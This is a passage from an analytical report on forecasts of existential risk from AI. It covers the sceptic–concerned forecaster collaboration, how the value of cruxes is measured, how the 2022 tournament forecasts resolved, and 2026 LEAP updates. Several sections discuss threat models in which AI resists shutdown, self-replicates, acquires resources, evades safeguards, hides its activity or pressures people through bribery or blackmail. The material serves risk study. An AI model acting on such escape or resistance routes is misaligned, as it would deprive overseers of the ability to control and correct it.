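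Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Part of the small convergence therefore came from the news, not from the sceptics' arguments. Their explanation also shows that some concerned participants' estimates depended heavily on how they expected society to respond.

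The two groups' final estimates did not overlap, ranging from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. For a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave a probability of 1% and the concerned group 32%.

In a closing survey, both groups could list most of each other's main arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. But the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Soares and Carlsmith have the same dispute over long chains of premises, and the two groups did not resolve it in eight weeks of discussion.

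### Powerful AI this century, displacement much later

The two groups gave similar odds that "powerful AI" would arrive by 2100. The term meant AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group. This could happen for reasons such as high cost or an agreement to hold the technology back.

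The sceptics' figures therefore imply about a 70% chance of widely deployed powerful AI, and the concerned group's imply 84%. If existential catastrophe can occur only when such AI is widely deployed, dividing each group's final estimate by its figure gives the risk in that case, which is about 0.17% for the sceptics and 24% for the concerned group. The ratio between the groups falls only from 167 to about 138. On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about arrival and deployment accounts for roughly 4% of the gap. The calculation combines medians from different questions, but this share is so small that even a large error would leave most of the gap unexplained.

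The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Displacement meant that AI's power over people would match or exceed the power people held over other species in 2023. The dates do not necessarily show how optimistic a forecaster was, because some participants thought displacement could be good.

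In their written reasons and three follow-up calls, sceptics explained why powerful AI might take centuries to displace humans. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks to need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones, and thought it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Some thought AI would run short of useful training data. Two thought the gains from reading text would be limited, and said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sight, sound and touch as humans do.

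Most of these reasons are doubts about what AI will be able to do. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work and still have technical reasons for a low estimate.

### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues sort most of the written arguments into four areas. The last column of the table shows how the distinction between technical and social steps applies to each area.

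| Source of disagreement | Sceptics | Concerned participants | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until AI far surpasses humans | It needs breakthroughs, better robots and time for adoption | Existing methods may be enough, and AI will speed up AI research | Mainly technical |
| How often AI develops goals that favour killing everyone | Such goals are a small share of those possible | Many goals give AI a reason to remove humans or use up what they need | Technical |
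| Difficulty of killing everyone | People are scattered and resilient | A far more intelligent AI would find a way | Technical |
| Society's response | Testing, regulation and early harm will lead people to act | Rules come late, and competition rewards haste | Social |

The first source is partly social, because several sceptics stressed how long people take to adopt new technology. The concerned group answered that AI capable of doing research would shorten that time. They also doubted that AI would need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

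The sceptics accepted that an AI with dangerous goals was possible but saw no strong reason to expect one. One argued that people kill cockroaches in their homes without trying to exterminate them everywhere. Others said that deception and violence have significant drawbacks, or that AI trained on human writing would probably absorb human values. Concerned participants replied that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the motives behind it, and may then behave differently in new situations. They also argued that somebody will eventually give a very capable system an unlimited goal, and that safe systems might be unable to stop it if their safety came from limits on what they could do.

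On the third source, the sceptics largely repeated the tournament teams' arguments about remote populations and logistics. One sceptic calculated that if only Papua New Guinea's rural subsistence farmers survived, more than seven million people would remain, well above this study's threshold of one million. Concerned participants thought an AI might first change the world so that far fewer people lived out of its reach.

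One sceptic compared society's response to that of an immune system reacting to each harm. The same sceptic described a "warning paradox", in which their forecast was low partly because worried researchers were working on the problem. Concerned participants pointed to nuclear near misses and slow action on climate change. They also expected less cautious developers to obtain the technology.

Nobody measured how much each source contributed to the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues single out the first two as themes underlying the debate. The groups' estimates for different routes to extinction by 2100 support the view that goals are important.

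| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI kills everyone unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Humans use AI to kill everyone | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

The sceptical and concerned groups' estimates are much closer for extinction caused by people misusing AI than for extinction caused by AI acting on its own. In cases of misuse, people supply the deadly goal, so disagreement about how often AI develops such goals does not matter. The comparison is imperfect, because very few people want to kill everyone, which keeps the concerned group's estimate for misuse low. Still, if the groups disagreed only about whether killing everyone was feasible, it would be hard to explain why they differed so much more over AI acting on its own.

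Some sceptics' reasons are hard to assign to any of the four sources, as one recorded call shows. A sceptic, alias Blake, doubted that current safeguards were sufficient and did not know whether people would invent better ones in time. Blake expected the eventual safeguards to be "haphazard and partially effective", but gave existential catastrophe only about a one in a thousand chance. Wesley, a concerned participant, could not see how these views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a huge number of futures nobody had imagined, and Blake thought that might be a fair description. Wesley asked why humans should end up fine in nearly all of them.

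Blake's estimate came largely from distrust of detailed predictions and an assumption that humanity usually survives, not from confidence in alignment research. The concerned group was more likely to start from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Both are general starting points that affect the probability a forecaster gives to every technical or social step.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

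The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers extended the deadline to the year 3023 and included outcomes less severe than existential catastrophe. The full list of "bad outcomes" was extinction through AI, the human population falling by more than half, and average human well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. These could result from misuse of AI as well as from misaligned AI.

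| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians for separate periods need not sum to the overall median. On either figure, the sceptics thought AI had a substantial chance of eventually doing enormous harm. The concerned group placed about 90% of its risk before 2100, compared with only about a fifth for the sceptics.

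The sceptics' 7.6% estimate for a bad outcome this century is more than 60 times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so they evidently thought humanity would survive or recover from most bad outcomes before 2100. Their 30% estimate for the longer run is hard to reconcile with confidence that people will keep correcting AI's failures indefinitely. But that estimate includes human misuse, so it isn't the probability that misaligned AI escapes control.

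### How to value a crux

A crux is useful only if its answer is uncertain and could change a forecaster's mind. An event that would raise someone's estimate from 1% to 90% is of little use as a crux if they think it has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her present estimate must equal the average of her possible later ones, so if it does not, she must lower her estimate to 15.7%:

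0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

The study's measure, the value of information, is the average size of these changes on a logarithmic scale. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event, it is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is zero if the new probability q equals the old probability p, and grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux is worth about 0.0045. If an infallible oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, the answer would be worth about 0.217. The crux therefore gives her about 2% of the information she could possibly gain, which was enough to make it comparable with the concerned group's best questions.

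A second measure compares how much two people disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer to a particular question. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

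For the pair of participants at the median on this measure, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the forecasts were as follows.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

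If evaluators found the abilities, both would become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise much more, so the gap would widen. The gap would narrow only if evaluators did not find them, because Yael would then become less worried. Combining the pair's odds gives a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic measure, the expected reduction is 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

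The reduction is so small partly for a mathematical reason. By the same averaging rule, someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. If a single likely event could settle the dispute, the two sides would already be closer. Another reason is that 2030 is 70 years before 2100, and the sceptics placed most of their risk after 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better questions may exist, and they did not ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together.

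### What would change the sceptics' estimates

The conditional forecasts also provide evidence about the reasons for the low estimates. The table gives each group's median probability of existential catastrophe if an event happens by 2030 and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: yes | Sceptics: no | Concerned: yes | Concerned: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
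| AI causes a major disaster, then a larger one | 1.3% | 0.10% | 17% | 23.4% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology capable of extinction by 2100 | 0.75% | 0.19% | 25% | 25% |
| The US adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.10% | 0.14% | 18% | 27.8% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months in AI development | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 21.8% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group confirm a solution to alignment in principle | 0.10% | 0.10% | 2% | 23.8% |

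The sceptics' median would rise about tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but would hardly depend on new laws, a pause or a solution to alignment. Those three events would affect the concerned group's estimates far more. The sceptics therefore do not seem to give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI by 2030 or researchers to solve alignment soon.

They may still trust people to respond to an emergency later. New laws are also an ambiguous sign. The laws themselves would reassure sceptics, but governments might pass them only after AI had become alarming, and that could hide some of the reassurance.

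The disaster question tests trust in correction more directly. It required AI to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and then, within three years, to cause a second event at least ten times as deadly or costly. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe would rise, since such disasters would suggest that AI was more dangerous and less well controlled than they had expected, but only to 1.3%. The concerned group's fall to 17% is less reliable. When its members spent only ten minutes on almost the same question, their median rose to 37%, and the forecasts they spent longer on ranged from 6% to 90%.

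Each group's most valuable question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of AI extinction risk to at least 5%, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would not change at all if the researchers did so. Participants probably saw such changes as a sign of new evidence, but they trusted only their own side to recognise it.

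The crux on dangerous abilities remains open until 31 December 2030. By late 2026, AI agents could carry out much longer computing tasks without help than in spring 2023, which makes it more plausible that they could plan replication and acquire resources. The median sceptic's 1% chance of a positive finding now looks low. But a positive finding still requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. Avoiding deactivation may be the hardest, because the largest models need specialised hardware, and an escaped copy would have to keep finding it while people tried to shut it down.

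A positive finding might not settle the argument either. One sceptic pointed out that models could only just meet the conditions, without harming anyone, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would also find it reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could detect such abilities in time.

### The conditional-trees study

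The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for better cruxes by asking people what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a comparable record, estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Like the tournament, the study defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

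The table lists the five questions with the highest scores. A question's score is the amount of information its answer would give a forecaster, on average, as a share of what they would get from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

| Event | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems restrict many people's rights, movement or assets | 2030 | 3.55% |
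| Deep learning reaches a set level of revenue | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

If the top question resolved yes, the forecasters would learn both that AI could kill many people and that humans had failed to respond well. This fits the view that superforecasters count on people to correct problems as they arise, but the question's score can't separate the effect of the deaths on their forecasts from the effect of the poor response.

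The second question covers several ways people could lose control over their lives without dying. For instance, AI systems might stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of its residents for at least three months. The forecasters evidently saw such events as informative about extinction, although the events would be far less severe than disempowerment in Carlsmith's sense.

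McCaslin and colleagues also compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than any of the popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The highest-scoring popular question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

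As in the 2023 collaboration, superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harm, while experts also considered whether anyone had aligned advanced AI. Only eight people forecast most of the questions, and they did so quickly, so the exact ranking could easily change. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference between the groups may reflect their existing views of the risk more than their training or forecasting skill.

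## How the 2022 short-run AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions had resolved. Four were about AI tests, and AI did better on all of them than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
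|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each of the four results between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. All four results reflect faster-than-expected improvement in large language models. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of about three. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but only if the results were independent. The experts did not do well either, since they gave each result a probability below 50%.

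The two groups also expected spending on AI training to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives yearly growth forecasts of 6.4% to 11% from the superforecasters, 5.7% to 19.5% from experts from several fields, and 34% to 91% from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, while 34% a year multiplies it by ten. Some tournament teams thought that companies could not keep increasing their budgets, or that a shortage of training data would keep models small, and either limit would be a good reason to expect slow progress.

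### Accuracy across all subjects

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The superforecasters expected less change than the domain experts in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

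The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to change score well on such questions, so a good score is weak evidence that someone can foresee an upheaval. On the AI questions, however, expecting the trend to weaken made forecasts less accurate.

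Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This counts equally against the ideas that the best forecasters can see that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. But the accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. If slow timelines were the main reason for low extinction estimates, the participants who did best on the AI questions should have been more worried than the rest, and a combined score could easily hide this.

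### Arrival dates in 2022 and 2026

In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the domain experts' was 2046. Hadshar reports a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the experts. Only nine AI experts answered, compared with more than 30 superforecasters.

The closest recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026, and the Institute published the results in June.

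| | Tournament, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | One system that passes a two-hour conversation test, answers questions in many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns a hard Atari game | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost |
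| How the question resolves | The system meets the four criteria | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists |
| Superforecasters' median | 2060 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts' median | 2046 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP's standard looks harder to meet, yet its superforecasters gave an earlier date. Part of the difference arises because the dates in the last two rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups gave that a probability of 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. For the experts, the overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065, passing 50% in about 2057. A similar adjustment would put the superforecasters' date in the mid-2050s, still a little before 2060.

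LEAP's question also requires people to predict what a panel will conclude, which may differ from what they believe. The Institute corrected its first LEAP report after readers found an error in how it presented a question framed this way.

The change since 2022 is still large. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, while LEAP's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance by 2047. The two groups may not be the same people, and LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, but the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

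Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. LEAP's superforecasters thought that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts' median was 2030. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their forecast of AI's effect on society in 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. The most common view among superforecasters changed from AI ranking with credit cards as a technology of the decade to AI ranking with electricity as a technology of the century.

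Even these revised forecasts look slow. AI had a three-hour time horizon on the software measure by spring 2026, close to what the panel expected for the end of the year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Todd, a member of the panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

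In the same month, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous math problems that each carry a $1 million award, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a result of this kind was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

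Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This supports Karger's suggestion that AI could become much more capable while society changed slowly, though a delay of a few years is much shorter than the decades many sceptics had in mind.

### Catastrophe estimates since 2022

In May and June 2026, LEAP's organisers asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the same threshold the tournament used. Superforecasters took part, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives only the experts' medians for this question and has no figure for extinction. The published LEAP results therefore include no direct update to the superforecasters' tournament estimates of 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction.

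The table compares the experts' new figures with those from 2022. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models.

| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
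| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts gave less than half the 2100 probability that the tournament's AI experts had given, even though AI had advanced faster than the tournament's participants expected. LEAP draws on a wider range of people, including economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. Its lower figure fits the critics' claim that the tournament attracted unusually worried specialists, but it is still more than twice the superforecasters' 2022 figure.

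LEAP did publish superforecasters' answers to two related questions. Their median forecast gave a 70% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In the Institute's other survey, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

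Some specialists have become much more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

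### What faster progress does to the extinction estimate

Faster AI progress should raise the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk a great deal if that estimate rested mainly on slow timelines, but less if it rested on what they expected to happen after powerful AI arrives. The survey taken after the tournament allows a rough test of both explanations.

The superforecasters in that survey gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 13% and, if it arrived, extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%. Their total of 0.225% leaves about 0.095% for the 87% of futures without AGI by 2070, which is a risk of about 0.11% within those futures. If q is a new probability of AGI by 2070, the total becomes

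q × 1% + (1 − q) × 0.11%

LEAP's forecasts suggest that q is about 60%, which makes the total 0.64%, almost three times the original figure. If AGI by 2070 were certain, the total would be 1%.

AGI that arrives in the 2040s would also have longer to do harm before 2100. The same superforecasters estimated a 3% risk by 2200, so 3% is a generous allowance for the extra time. Using it instead of 1% brings the total to about 1.8%.

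Both readings are therefore partly right. Faster timelines could multiply the median superforecaster's estimate by three to eight, but the result would still be below 2%, because these forecasters thought humanity would very probably survive AGI. The AI experts in the survey should revise their figures too. If they also raised their probability of AGI by 2070 to 60% and changed nothing else, their total would go from 2% to about 4%.

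The Good Judgment team's estimate has less room to rise because the team already gave the Timelines premise an 80% probability. Certainty that APS systems will become feasible would raise the team's direct estimate only from 1% to 1.25%.

These calculations assume that faster progress leaves the later probabilities unchanged. LEAP's experts evidently disagreed, since they put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. In their rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, while in the slow one it is a capable assistant. Speed may not explain the whole difference. As Alexander explains in a discussion of forecasts about elections and the economy, a conditional forecast can also reflect other things that tend to accompany the condition. For example, rapid progress might be more likely if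 governments regulate AI weakly, and weak regulation would itself add to the risk.

Measuring what AI can do also doesn't show how society would change, so METR (2025) surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about the consequences of faster AI research. People who look at the same measurements disagree about whether automated AI research will transform the economy.

### Whether underrated AI would also be harder to correct

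Another reason to raise the estimates is that High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment depend partly on how capable AI is. Someone who underrates AI may therefore underrate its ability to get round safeguards, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown. Asking people to assume AGI will be built does not fully remove this error, because they may imagine a system that is barely better than a person and improves slowly afterwards.

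If this is right, the later premises matter much more than Timelines. If faster progress justified doubling the Good Judgment team's estimates for High-Impact Failures (from 25% to 50%) and Disempowerment (from 5% to 10%), the team's direct estimate would rise fourfold, to 4%. No change to Timelines could raise it that much.

The recent forecasting misses in mathematics give the argument some support. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration made a similar assumption when they predicted that a long tail of difficult tasks would keep people in charge for centuries. AI went from solving contest problems to solving famous open ones in about a year, so forecasters who relied on such long delays should rely on them less.

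Another reason to take it seriously is that optimists and pessimists agreed, in LEAP's written answers, that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. Much of the superforecasters' confidence that problems would be corrected seems to have depended on having that time. For example, a law that takes four years to pass may be useless if AI systems change completely every year, though it may be adequate if they improve slowly.

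However, the four tournament forecasts that missed were all about tests of reading, knowledge and mathematics. Many of the teams' doubts about extinction concerned whether AI could run chip factories, carry out laboratory experiments or reach remote villages. Winning a gold medal in mathematics does not show that an AI can run a mine, so someone whose low estimate rested on such physical obstacles has less reason to change it than someone who doubted that AI could plan or reason.

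Better AI also helps defenders. If forecasters underrated AI that attacks computer networks, they probably also underrated AI that finds and fixes weaknesses in those networks. The argument is strongest where defenders cannot trust their own systems, or where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some LEAP forecasters had already taken Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. These events make it harder to argue that nobody will restrict a profitable system. But the government acted after the models' release, and cutting off customers is much easier than stopping a system that is trying to keep running. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could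 kill 10% of humanity, and neither event tests that expectation.

Faster progress is therefore a good reason to raise the estimates for High-Impact Failures, and for Disempowerment to the extent that it depends on speed or on AI's intellectual ability. The doubling above is only an illustration, because the short-run questions did not measure how well people can contain a misaligned system and so their results do not determine the right multiplier.

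### How far to defer to the forecasts

A policy decision can depend on whose forecasts one trusts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers it may bring. For the dangerous period the report considers, the forecasts of the tournament's domain experts imply an annual extinction risk 143 times as high as those of the superforecasters. The report's author does not claim the expertise to judge the participants' arguments, and prefers the superforecasters' estimates.

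It is sensible to rely on forecasters' general record of accuracy when one can't judge the arguments, but that is no longer a reason to defer only to superforecasters. In July 2026 an AI model matched them on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. The four AI models on the institute's dashboard gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a median probability of 12.3%, almost six times the superforecasters' figure from 2022.

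The AI models' estimates for 2050, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, don't resolve the question either. Alexander reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and thinks researchers still need to learn how forecasting skill declines on unfamiliar kinds of question. Human forecasters may have the same problem, since five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional on earlier ones and none resembles an ordinary forecasting question, such as one about next year's election.

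In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) finds forecasts of smaller losses more promising than forecasts of extinction, because people can check them and they may be informative about larger losses. He also describes a computer company that carefully forecast total demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. A single probability of extinction has the same weakness, because it doesn't identify which failure to prepare for.

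The 2022 misses are a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI, but not to shift all of that trust to the experts. A reader who gave the two groups equal weight would have averaged the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% to get an extinction estimate of about 1.7%. Treating the four AI results as one surprise makes the experts three times as credible as the superforecasters, which raises the weighted average to 2.3%. This increase is probably too large, because it assumes that forecasters who were less wrong about test scores are also less wrong about extinction, and the scoring found no sign of such a link.

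Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters in 2023, partly because he doubted that their record extended to long-range questions. That doubt looks better justified now. But he also gave some weight to financial markets and academic economists, who did not seem to expect explosive growth from AI, and so far there has been none.

The misses give Carlsmith's side of the argument only limited support, because he and the Good Judgment team disagreed mainly about damage, disempowerment and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. On Timelines, the team was already more confident than he was. Superforecasters deserve little deference on how fast AI will improve, because extending the trend would have produced better forecasts. Their expectation that people will contain AI's failures deserves somewhat more, because they have long experience of forecasting how governments behave,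 though not how governments behave when a system resists them. Their record gives no reason to defer to them on whether a future under AI rule would be a catastrophe.
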